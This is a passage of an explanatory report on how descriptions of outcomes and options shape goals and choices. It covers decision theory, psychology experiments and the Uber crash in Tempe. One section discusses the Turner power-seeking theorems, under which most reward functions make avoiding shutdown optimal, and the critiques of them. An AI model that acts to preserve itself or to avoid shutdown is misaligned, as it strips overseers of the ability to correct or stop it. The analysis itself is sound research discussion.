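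Her answer depends on which outcomes the agent itself distinguishes. She grants that a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days isn't inconsistent, so it faces no obvious internal pressure to change. She suggests understanding an internal preference as a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That requires outcomes that can occur more than once, and in Shah's construction none do. Her argument therefore seems sound for agents that already respond to recurring things such as money or clicks, which is how she expects most AI systems with preferences to start out, but it doesn't show that every capable agent must respond to such things. Pressure can also come from outside the agent. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, you have a reason to change the AI.

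Another answer to Shah is that the twitching robot's utility function can't be used to predict anything, because writing it down requires already knowing every twitch. A program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the world, works out the consequences of each movement and then picks the twitch. On this view, a system is goal-directed if treating it as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. By this test, a chess program is goal-directed and the twitching robot is not. But the best way to predict something depends on who is predicting, so passing the test is not in itself a reason to fear a system. Someone who knows nothing about computers may best predict a laptop's behaviour by supposing that it wants things.

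### Counting objectives

Shah's construction does not show whether objectives that reward twitching are common or rare. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many Markov decision processes, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and to avoid being shut down.

For example, suppose a robot can stay forever in any of three rooms or in an "off" state, and its objective is to maximise its long-run average reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in only 6 of them, and the other 18 favour staying on. Turner and colleagues call the full set of reassignments an *orbit*. "Most" means that in the orbit of every reward function, at least as many members favour one action as favour the other.

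The proof relies on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes "off" the best place to stay, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for a room makes staying on best. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on, so at least half of each orbit favours staying on. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), raised the bound to three-quarters for an environment with four resting places like these. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though few resemble the game's actual score.

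In this version of the claim, a representation biases behaviour across many objectives. The theorem relies on counting states, so the result can change with how a model divides the world into states. Turner himself later compared different ways of doing this, using an agent that changes the pixels in an image. A smaller version of his example has a robot, a lamp and two buttons, one red and one blue. The robot first decides whether to leave the buttons connected to the lamp or disconnect them permanently. It then presses a button ten times, choosing red or blue each time. If the buttons are connected, the lamp turns the colour of each button pressed. Otherwise it stays dark.

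| What an outcome records | Possible outcomes if disconnected | Possible outcomes if connected | Share of rankings that favour disconnecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp's final colour | 1 | 2 | 1 in 3 |
| The lamp's colour after every press | 1 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,025 |
| The lamp's colour and the robot's choice of button at every press | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 in 2 |

The last column shows the proportion of all strict rankings of the outcomes in which the top outcome requires disconnecting. The lamp and the buttons are the same in every row. When outcomes record the whole sequence of colours, disconnecting is a bad idea under almost every ranking. If they also record the presses, this bias disappears, because an objective can then depend on which dead button the robot presses, and disconnecting no longer leaves the robot with fewer possible outcomes. Turner found that typical objectives of this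 last kind favour nothing in particular, and that the best behaviour under them would look like random twitching. Shah's utility function is also of this kind.

The effect of adding detail therefore varies. The tilt grows stronger from the first row to the second and disappears in the third. Staying within an ordinary Markov decision process doesn't avoid the issue. If a designer adds a log of past presses to the state, as Alice might when adding memory, then counting only final states, there are as many after disconnecting as after staying connected.

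### What "most objectives" means

The theorems assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state in full, and that its policy is optimal. The environment also needs enough symmetry for the swaps to work, and irregular chance events can spoil that. The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise average reward and so ignore anything temporary. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise. They also say they don't yet formally understand when an agent that gains power in their sense takes it from others.

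Turner has since become much more sceptical. He now considers his comparison of outcome descriptions practically irrelevant to making AI safe, because real policies aren't optimal and the reward used in training is not the trained system's goal. David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such theorems bear on whether AI will soon threaten humanity. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thinks the idea may be of limited use for prediction, since an agent's options can't always be clearly ranked.

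Even if every assumption held, the meaning of "most objectives" would depend on how the model counts states. For a fixed list of states, the count is exact and doesn't depend on guesses about the size of the rewards. But the lamp doesn't determine which of the three lists to use. Turner and colleagues note that "most" gives equal weight to every member of an orbit, although some may be more likely than others in practice. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

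An analyst could replace the equal weights with probabilities based on the objectives that people write or that training produces. Hardly anyone would write an objective that depends on which dead buttons a robot presses. Even with outcomes as fine as those in the third row, nearly all the probability would go to objectives that ignore the presses, and the tilt towards staying connected would probably return. Its size would depend on whether people cared about the lamp's final colour or the whole sequence, and on which colours they wanted. If they mostly wanted the lamp dark, the tilt would favour disconnecting.

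## How does the set of options settle what an agent ought to do?

Recording more about each outcome doesn't help an agent who can't bring about the best one. Suppose the dispatcher's model now records how many patients survive, so she can see that Plan B, with 27.5 survivors per hundred calls, is the best plan on her menu. Her menu leaves out Plan D, which would train volunteers in the villages to use defibrillators and would save 33.

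Two dispatchers might feel very differently about Plan D. One would adopt it at once, and the other would reject it because she thinks only professionals should treat patients. If they agree about the other plans, they will make the same choice from any menu without Plan D, and nobody watching could tell them apart. (A program trying to learn their values might even conclude that both had turned the volunteers down.)

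The first dispatcher's utility function ranks 33 survivors above 27.5, but this ranking doesn't affect what she does because none of her options leads to 33. This differs from merging outcomes, which made some preferences impossible to express.

Whether the dispatcher ought to have chosen Plan D anyway may depend on why it was missing. *Options as mentalia* (2026) defines options as courses of behaviour that people represent in their minds and believe are feasible for them. On this definition, she could lack Plan D because she had never imagined it, or because she had imagined it but assumed she couldn't carry it out. Experiments can measure how often people overlook good options, but whether people ought to have taken those options depends on what counts as an option, and philosophers disagree about that.

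### What counts as an option

Expected utility theory can't recommend an action until the agent's options are specified. As Hedden (2012) points out in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, one can calculate an expected utility for any proposition, including "someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago". That proposition would have a very high expected utility, but nobody can bring it about now. Hedden uses the example of a hiker called Jane to show that it isn't enough to limit the options to what the agent is able to do.

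Jane comes to a fast-flowing creek that would reach the middle of her thighs. She is in fact able to ford it, and that would be the best thing to do, but she seriously doubts that she can. To put invented numbers on this, say that getting across is worth 10 to her, turning back 4 and being swept away −100, and that she gives herself an 80% chance of getting across. If "ford the creek" is an option, it scores 10, because fording a creek includes reaching the other side. The risk of failure drops out of the calculation. "Decide to ford the creek" scores

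0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12

so she should turn back.

Hedden concludes that a person's options at a given moment are the decisions she can make then. Treating options as decisions also lets a model include any harm that comes from the deciding itself. He imagines someone who believes that God punishes people for deciding to skip church but not for oversleeping. "Stay at home" might score well if she would most likely do so by oversleeping, but "decide to stay at home" would not.

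Hedden also wants people with the same beliefs and desires to have the same options. Suppose Jane would get across her creek, but a double with exactly the same thoughts would fail to cross a similar one. Neither woman can tell which of the two she is. A theory implying that one ought to cross and the other ought to go home would be useless as advice, and if both went home, it would be unfair to criticise only one of them. Both can decide to ford the creek, so on his theory they have the same options.

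Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues that even decisions fail this test. For any person at any moment, there could be a double with the same thoughts who is about to be hit by a bus. The double has no options, because there is no time to decide anything. If people with the same thoughts always have the same options, then nobody ever has any, which is absurd.

Hedden considered a related case, in which a demon would strike someone down for starting to make a particular decision. He concluded that rationality makes no demands on that person. Koon replies with a case in which a guardian angel would intervene only to stop a man from deciding to jump into a woodchipper. The man spends his savings on lottery tickets when he could have invested them. He has chosen badly, even though the angel never has to intervene.

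Koon therefore lets a person's options depend on the world outside her head. Each option specifies everything she does, over a short interval, with the muscles and mental faculties she can consciously control. This gives her an enormous number of options, though Koon suspects that any theory would do the same if worked out in enough detail. In Jane's case, the two theories have nearly the same result, since neither counts "ford the creek" as an option.

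Hedden required that people believe they can do whatever counts as an option for them, although Koon reports that Hedden later dropped this requirement. Koon is more helpful about the dispatcher, and would separate what someone ought to do given her beliefs from what she ought to do given her evidence. A dispatcher who had ignored a stack of reports on volunteer schemes ought to choose Plan B given her beliefs and Plan D given her evidence.

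Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, thinks that treating options as decisions is nearly right, but that ordinary language can't describe the decisions finely enough. He borrows Richard Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman, who adjusts his aim to the wind and the rifle. The marksman chooses among thousands of slightly different postures, but he couldn't describe them and might not be able to identify them afterwards. Schwarz takes options to be labels for the internal states that control behaviour, much like a robot's motor commands. A label implies nothing about the world by itself, so the robot has to learn what tends to follow each command. For example, it might learn that a certain command has an 80% chance of moving it left and a 20% chance of leaving it where it is.

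On this theory, the lists of options people write down are nearly always simplifications. Schwarz thinks the missing details would rarely change what the agent ought to do. That is plausible when the missing detail is the angle of a rifle, but it isn't true of the dispatcher's list, which omits the best plan.

In *What Are Our Options?*, Douglas Portmore considers actions that take time and argues that a person's options are the actions that are "scrupulously securable" by her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains, this means roughly that she could now form an intention that would lead her to perform the action, without needing any attitude that she shouldn't have. Suppose that at two o'clock Doug wants to make sure he eats a healthy dinner at six instead of pizza. If the only way to do this is to convince himself, irrationally,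 that his life depends on it, then the healthy dinner is not one of his options at two o'clock.

### Professor Procrastinate

Holly Smith introduced the best-known case about later choices in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed it in 1986. In this case, a student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper. Suppose the result is worth 10 if she accepts and writes the review, 5 if she declines and the student gets mediocre comments from someone else, and 0 if she accepts and never writes it. She is able to write the review, but if she accepts, she won't.

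| Menu | Value of each option | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Accept: 0; decline: 5 | Decline |
| Three options | Accept and write: 10; accept and not write: 0; decline: 5 | Accept and write |

The professor, the student and the values of the results are the same in both rows. The second menu only splits "accept" into two options, but this changes the advice from not accepting to accepting and writing, which requires her to accept. "Accept" scores 0 on the first menu because its value is the value of what would happen if she accepted.

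Jackson and Pargetter think that both pieces of advice are correct, each for its own set of options. They also think the professor can do everything she ought to do. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they point out that if she did accept and write, it would no longer be true that she wouldn't write after accepting, so the reason for declining would disappear. But they have to give up the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them, because they say she ought to accept and write but deny that she ought to accept. Their view also leaves open which set of options she should use when she answers the student.

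Other philosophers choose a side. *Possibilists* say she ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing she can do. Most *actualists* say she ought to decline, because of what she would actually do later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst result, however terrible. Critics object that actualism excuses people for their own bad character. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Most actualists have to say that he ought to kill one today, although he could kill nobody on either day.

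These objections appeal to moral views about excuses and harm, so the case supports the idea that values come first, in that people use their values to decide which set of options is right. But the values in the table aren't enough to decide this, because someone who knew only that 10 is better than 5 and 5 is better than 0 couldn't tell the professor how to reply.

Theories of options are one way to settle the matter. Hedden says the professor has only one menu, the decisions she can make now. If *q* is her probability that she would carry out a decision to accept and write, and she would otherwise accept without writing, that decision has an expected value of 10*q*, which beats declining only if *q* is more than a half. She expects to procrastinate, so she ought to decline. (On one view of decisions, she can't make a decision that she believes she won't carry out.) Hedden adds that she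 may still deserve criticism for being weak-willed, or for believing without good evidence that she is, but not for declining.

On Portmore's theory, the answer depends on why she wouldn't write. If nothing she could resolve now would get the review written, then "accept and write" isn't an option and she ought to decline. If a sincere resolution now would be enough, and she would fail only because she would accept without meaning to do the work, then it is an option and she ought to take it. Critics object that this theory still lets some people escape obligations by having bad enough dispositions.

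The dispatcher's missing plan could have the same structure. If the ambulance service would train the volunteers once and then let their skills lapse, the figure of 33 survivors applies to "train the volunteers and keep training them". "Start training volunteers" might lead to far fewer survivors, perhaps fewer than Plan B. Adding Plan D to the options therefore isn't enough, because somebody has to decide how much of the future its description includes.

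### Which alternatives to compare

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, have debated sets of options since at least 1968, when Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that utilitarianism contradicts itself. On the version he considered, an act is obligatory exactly when it does more good than any alternative. Suppose the best thing a teacher can do on a warm day is to open the window and shut the classroom door. Then he ought to open the window, and he ought to shut the door. But this seems to mean that each act does more good than the other, which is impossible.

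Lars Bergström replied that two acts are alternatives only if nobody can do both. Opening the window and shutting the door are compatible, so the teacher doesn't have to compare them. This resolves the example but doesn't determine which menu to use. Both of the professor's menus meet Bergström's condition, because the options on each menu exclude one another.

Another of Smith's cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, shows that coarse options can cause trouble even when everything happens at once. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She is about to change lanes, which is illegal there, and she isn't going to accelerate. With invented values that match Smith's ranking, her possibilities are:

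| | Doesn't accelerate | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane | 10 | 0 (hits the truck) |
| Changes lanes | 3 | 5 |

Since the driver isn't going to accelerate, staying in her lane is better than changing lanes, by 10 to 3. Since she is going to change lanes, accelerating is better than not accelerating, by 5 to 3. If she follows both pieces of advice, she stays in her lane, accelerates and drives into the truck.

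Smith's solution is to compare only complete descriptions of what Jones could do at that moment, which are the four cells of the table. This seems right in the tunnel case, because Jones controls the steering wheel and the accelerator at the same time. It is harder to apply to the professor, who can't write the review at the moment she answers the request.

Lumping alternatives together can also make a bad option look good. Suppose a man would kill someone at home if he didn't gamble there. If his options are listed as "gamble at home" and "don't gamble at home", he ought to gamble, because the value of not gambling depends on what he would actually do instead, which is commit murder. But "don't gamble at home" also includes going to work, which he could do and which would be better than gambling or killing.

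Most of these cases involve bad character, but Smith and Krister Bykvist both note that people can also fail to do the best thing because they are ignorant, clumsy or unable to understand what a later step involves. Those reasons are probably more common in a public service like the dispatcher's.

### Splitting an option under moral uncertainty

Bykvist returned to the problem of how to divide up options when he co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020), a book about what people should do when they are unsure which moral theory is true. If the theories all measure how good each option is on a common scale, the book recommends scoring each option by its average value across the theories, weighted by the person's confidence in each theory. Splitting an option into equally good versions then does no harm, because an option's score doesn't depend on how many others there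 are.

Some theories, however, only rank options. On one reading of Kant, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask by how much. One proposal for such theories is to use a voting method called the Borda rule. In its simple form, an option gets one point from a theory for each option that the theory ranks below it, and those points are multiplied by the person's credence in the theory. The person ought to choose the option with the highest total across all the theories.

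Suppose someone has promised to visit a friend but could help a stranger instead. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours keeping the promise and 0.4 in one that favours helping the stranger. Keeping the promise gets 0.6 points and helping gets 0.4, so she should keep it. Then she notices that she could reach the stranger by bus or by taxi. Both theories rank the bus slightly higher, because the taxi wastes a little money.

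| Option | Points from the first theory (credence 0.6) | Points from the second theory (credence 0.4) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Help, going by bus | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Help, going by taxi | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Now she should break the promise and take the bus, though she has learned nothing new about promises or strangers. The bus wins because it scores a point under both theories for being better than the taxi.

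Splitting an option can also make it lose. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Sophie can let a runaway train kill five people, flick a switch so that it kills one person on another track, or push a large man in front of it. Flicking the switch wins under the Borda rule. But if she can flick it left or right, with no moral difference between the two, doing nothing wins. For theories that do measure how good options are but share no common scale, the book proposes rescaling their values to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. Splitting an option changes the variance, so this method has the same problem.

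The proposed repair gives every option a size, called a *measure*, and the sizes add up to 1. When an option splits, its parts share its size. An option's score from each theory is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. If Sophie's three original options each have a size of 1/3, the two ways of flicking the switch might get 1/6 each. Flicking the switch wins whether or not she distinguishes left from right. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill says that a measure allows some options to "represent a larger part of possibility space than others".

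This works perfectly when the parts are exactly tied, as left and right are. It is less reliable when one part is slightly better. If keeping the promise has a size of 1/2 and each way of helping has a size of 1/4, the scores are

keep the promise: 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

help, going by bus: 0.6 × (0.25 − 0.5) + 0.4 × (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.15

so she should still break her promise. With the size of the promise fixed at 1/2, keeping it wins only if the bus has a size above 0.3, leaving less than 0.2 for the taxi.

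The repair also requires someone to choose the options' sizes before the theories' rankings can be combined. A theory that only ranks options doesn't supply these sizes, and it is hard to say how much of the space of possibilities a bus ride takes up. Giving every option on the first list the same size would bring back the original problem. If Sophie had counted left and right separately from the start, her first list would have had four options, each with a size of 1/4, and doing nothing would win again.

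## What do people leave out when they frame a decision?

Unlike Professor Procrastinate, whose options are given in the thought experiment, people facing real decisions usually have to list their own, mostly from memory. Psychologists have measured how much they miss.

### Forgotten aims

An *aim* is one thing a person wants from a decision. Decision analysts call this an "objective", but in this report that word means the whole ranking of outcomes. If someone choosing a business school forgets her aim of living near her family, she may describe each school without its location, and then no ranking of those descriptions can take distance into account.

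*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested how well people can list their own aims. In three studies, business students wrote down everything they wanted from a decision. They then read a master list of about thirty aims, ticked the ones that mattered to them and matched these to their own notes. A ticked aim with no match counted as one the student had missed.

| Decision | Usable sample | Time to think | Aims listed unaided | Aims missed |
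|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school (already chosen) | 62 full-time students | One session | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (already chosen) | 70 executive students | One session | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship (not yet chosen) | 28 first-year students | One week | 6.8 | 7.9 |

On average, the students missed slightly more aims than they thought of, though in the second and third studies the difference could be due to chance. Haste doesn't explain the result, because the internship students, who were choosing internships at the time, had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people.

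Many of the missed aims were important. In the first study, 71% of students had missed at least one of the five aims they ranked highest, and 10% had missed the top one. Students might have ranked an aim higher because they remembered thinking of it themselves, so in the second study Bond and colleagues waited a week before asking for the rankings. This time 79% had missed one of their top five and 35% had missed the top one. The internship students rated each aim from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to the aims they had listed and 6.8 to the ones they had missed.

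Bond and colleagues also describe how Keeney began interviewing twelve executives in 1995 at Seagate Software, which a maker of disc drives was assembling from about a dozen firms it had bought. He talked to each for about an hour, asked about customers, shareholders and society, and let them revise their lists of aims afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific aims, which the managers agreed represented what the company wanted. The average executive had named 14 of them. All twelve had mentioned building a good software organisation and six had mentioned benefits to customers, but only one had named any aim for society.

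The Seagate figures are harder to interpret than the students', because an executive who leaves out an aim but agrees the company should have it hasn't necessarily forgotten it. The head of sales, for example, may leave staff benefits to a colleague.

### Did the master list put ideas in their heads?

People may tick an item because it sounds sensible, even if they would never have cared about it otherwise. Bond and colleagues think this is unlikely, since the students were anonymous and had little reason to look thorough. They also added a decoy to the internship ratings, "allows me to mentor other employees", which no student had listed. It scored only 2.9, so the students weren't rating everything highly. But the decoy wasn't on the master list, so we can't tell from its low score whether students would have ticked it there.

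The number of missed aims also depends on how finely the master list divides them. The internship list had separate entries for improving one's résumé, becoming more attractive to employers and getting a full-time offer from the same firm. A student who wrote "help me get a job" could match that note to all three, but if she matched it to only one, she would appear to have missed the other two. Bond and colleagues believe that matching errors mostly made the count of missed aims too low, because some students claimed far-fetched matches. One student matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making networking contacts.

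Neither point settles whether the students already had these aims and left them off their first lists, or acquired them by reading the master list. In the second case, a representation of the decision helped create their values. The high rankings a week later fit both explanations. Either way, a student who relied on her first list would have chosen without considering those aims.

She might still have chosen the same school, since aims often go together. A school with a good reputation, for example, may also have helpful alumni. Bond and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that forgetting aims made anyone's decision worse, but they cite research on organisations by Nutt, who found in 1998 that using a wider set of criteria led to better decisions.

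### Which prompts help?

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for ways to help people remember more of their aims. In their largest experiment, 295 business students listed an average of 6.4 aims for an internship. Each student then received one of six prompts at random. Five began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant aims at first, and that most can think of more.

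| Prompt | Average number of aims added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

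Just asking students to check their lists did very little. Most seem to have thought they were finished until the warning persuaded them otherwise. Asking for nine more aims worked best, although the average student added only about five. The category headings may have helped a little beyond the warning, but that difference could be due to chance.

Students rated the added aims about as highly as the original ones, at 7.23 and 7.28 out of 9. But the warning had also told them that the aims people miss at first are just as important, which may have raised their ratings of the added aims. In a smaller experiment with no such warning, twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 aims for a dissertation topic, then added 4.5 more when they saw headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". Those who added aims rated the new ones at 7.3 and the original ones at 7.7.

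Giving people examples seems to have made them leave out more aims. In an experiment with 158 usable responses from new business students, some students received a list that already contained four aims, including "school reputation" and "school ranking". They later ticked an average of 10.8 aims they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who started with a blank page. Bond and colleagues suggest that the examples anchored people's thinking. If so, someone who starts another person's list can unintentionally narrow the rest of it.

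Bond and colleagues think people miss aims partly because they stop too early and partly because they keep thinking of the same kind of aim. When they asked students why they had missed aims for choosing a poster, about half of the 78 who answered described narrow thinking and over a third described too little thought. Bond and colleagues also sorted the aims in the 2008 data into four categories. In the first study, students had listed an average of 2.60 aims in their best-covered category and 0.58 in their worst-covered category. The expected averages were 1.84 and 1.36 if they had recalled aims without regard to category.

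But the analysis picked out each student's best and worst categories after counting the aims in them. That would produce a gap between them even if aims came to mind at random, just as the luckiest of four people tossing coins will usually get more heads than average. The evidence for narrow thinking is therefore weaker than the evidence that people miss aims. Keeney had already developed a method to help analysts draw out more of a client's aims.

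### "All other problems"

A decision maker also has to list what could happen. Nobody can name every possibility, but adding a catch-all such as "anything else" makes the list complete. People can still give the catch-all too little probability.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012). A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs covered the reasons a car might not start, with branches such as a weak battery and a defective fuel system, and a final branch for "all other problems". People estimated how many of 100 failures belonged under each branch. Some saw a tree with several of the main branches missing.

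Suppose that people who see the full tree put 40 of the 100 failures under three of its branches. People who see the tree without those branches should add those 40 to "all other problems". In the experiment, both students and experienced garage mechanics were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Ignorance of cars therefore can't be the whole explanation.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for this kind of error. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which causes belong under "all other", or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Trust would be fairly sensible if an expert drew the tree, but it would also mean that people look less hard for gaps in a model when its source seems authoritative.

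This kind of omission can change a decision without affecting anyone's values. A driver may know exactly how much she would mind a breakdown caused by faulty ignition, but if her tree has no ignition branch and she underestimates "all other problems", she will give such a breakdown too little weight when she calculates expected utility.

### Splitting one entry into two

Fischhoff and colleagues also showed some people a tree with one branch split in two. Together, the two parts seemed more important than the single branch had, even though nothing about the car was different.

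Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt found a similar effect on values in 1988. They asked people to weight the attributes of a decision, meaning the features used to compare options. People gave an aim more total weight when it was split into more attributes. For example, an ambulance service might start with two attributes, patient health and cost, and weight them equally. If it then splits patient health into survival, disability and pain, those three weights should still add up to half the total, but the 1988 results suggest they would probably add up to more.

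The splitting experiments go further than the studies of forgotten aims. The students who forgot aims may have had fixed values and failed to write some of them down. In the splitting experiments, people considered the same aims under both descriptions but weighted them differently, so the description affected the objective.

Someone who thinks values come first could reply that the extra detail reminds people what is at stake. Perhaps "patient health" sounded abstract until the word "pain" appeared, and the higher weight is closer to what they really care about. The fault trees give some reason to doubt this, because Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to existing branches had only small effects. That suggests the number of separate entries matters more than the amount of information. But people in that study were estimating how often cars fail, and weights may work differently.

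### Options that don't seem possible

People also leave out options. In 1987, Gettys and colleagues asked students to suggest solutions to a parking shortage at their university, and individual students thought of only a small part of the good ones. Lack of time, knowledge or interest could explain much of that. Other research suggests that people's morals also affect which options they consider.

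In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) gave people short stories about someone with a problem and asked whether various actions were possible for that person. In an example from Phillips (2017), Josh's car breaks down near a busy intersection while he is on his way to catch a flight. The actions were ordinary (hailing a taxi), unlikely to work (fixing the car by banging on it), physically impossible (teleporting), immoral (sneaking onto public transport) or irrational (selling the car for a ride to the airport). The stories included 144 actions in total. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, while the others had time to reflect.

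People gave much the same answers about ordinary actions whether they were hurried or had time to reflect. But hurried people were much more likely to call immoral actions impossible, and to a lesser extent irrational ones. Published summaries give different figures for the size of the effect. In TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips writes that hurried participants called immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40% of the time, and that people who reflected rarely did. According to Harvard's *Me, steal?* (2017), the figures for immoral actions were as high as half under time pressure and a quarter after reflection.

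Phillips thinks this is a useful shortcut. Josh could do infinitely many things and can't consider them all without missing his flight, so it helps to start with those that would work and be worth doing. Cushman adds in the Harvard article that a wrong action may be less tempting if it doesn't seem possible. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews research from across the cognitive sciences and concludes that the actions people consider by default are both likely and "generally valuable".

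Later experiments have repeated the basic result. Watkins and Brandt (2019) repeated it in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected their data. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* also repeated it, using 240 actions and recruiting 192 people. In one of its stories, Emily has baked a birthday cake for her son's class and discovers that it contains nuts, which one child is allergic to. The immoral actions include lying and saying the cake is nut-free.

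The second of these studies also provides evidence against the possibility that hurried people were saying "no" to everything or answering at random. A general habit of saying "no" wouldn't explain why they were more willing than others to call physically impossible actions possible. Random answers should have weakened the connections between different moral judgments, such as whether an action is "okay" and whether someone "should" do it, but time pressure strengthened those connections.

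### Do values filter the menu?

These results support the objection that values come before the representation. If immoral actions seem impossible at first glance, people's values narrow the options before they start comparing them. The dispatcher who thinks only professionals should treat patients, for example, might never consider Plan D, the volunteer scheme. A separate theory holds that people's goals also shape their mental categories.

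But the filter doesn't always match what people believe on reflection. After thinking about it, participants mostly agreed that Josh could sneak onto a train. Watkins and Brandt also tested whether the filter adapts to circumstances. In war, it is permissible to kill enemy combatants but not civilians, so people might more readily see killing as possible there. The effect varied with how bad an action was, but the war setting didn't change it as the researchers expected. One explanation is that the filter relies on what is usually right, even in unusual situations. The options a person considers may then reflect her moral habits more than her considered view of the case.

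Beliefs about what is possible may also affect moral judgments. In *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, another 584 people judged whether the actions were morally acceptable. When hurried, they were more likely to call merely improbable actions unacceptable, such as Emily discovering a nut-free cake in the house. Across the 240 actions, their quick moral judgments correlated closely with other people's quick judgments of what was possible. The paper also cites experiments in which young children tended to say that improbable events were wrong and deserved punishment. Most of this evidence is correlational, but it suggests that people's values and the options they consider influence each other.

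In all these experiments on possibility, the researchers supplied every action, so participants never had to think of one. This limits what the experiments can show about the claim about menus, because calling an action impossible is different from failing to think of it. The wording may also matter. People often say "I can't take her lunch" when they mean that they shouldn't, and a hurried reader might understand "possible" in the same way. Phillips found a similar pattern with "could", "might" and "may", but those words are ambiguous too. Better evidence is his finding that judgments about whether someone was forced to act followed the quick answers about possibility more closely than the reflective ones.

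Kouchaki, Smith and Savani (2018), in *Does Deciding Among Morally Relevant Options Feel Like Making a Choice?*, ran eight studies, with 2,217 participants, of people making their own decisions. In the first, 200 Americans imagined making four decisions: whether to recycle some junk mail, smoke marijuana, vote for a ban on firearms, and advise a friend to have an abortion. They rated how much each was a moral issue on a five-point scale and, after deciding, how much they agreed that they "didn't have a choice". For each extra point on the moral scale, people's sense of having a choice was lower by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

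In another of the studies, people looked less at the option they eventually rejected when they saw the decision as a moral one. They could still have gone back to that option, because it stayed on the screen, but someone who draws up a list of options for another person may leave such an option out altogether. If the dispatcher leaves Plan D off the service's list because she disapproves of volunteers, a successor who would welcome them won't find the plan there.

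## What happened when built systems lacked a category or an option?

The dispatcher's successor could still ask a colleague what is missing from the list. A machine that has to act within seconds can't, so it depends more on the categories and options it already has. Investigators may also be able to use its logs to trace how a missing category or option affected its actions.

### The crash in Tempe

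On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was controlling the car, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

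The system put each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its recent positions and the typical goal of its class. For example, the system assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as standing still. Pedestrians had no explicit goal either, unless they were near a crosswalk. The system could still predict that a pedestrian would cross elsewhere, but only from her observed movement while it continued to classify her as a pedestrian. Whenever an object changed class, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions.

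The woman was crossing from the car's left, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and moving along the left lane |
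| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

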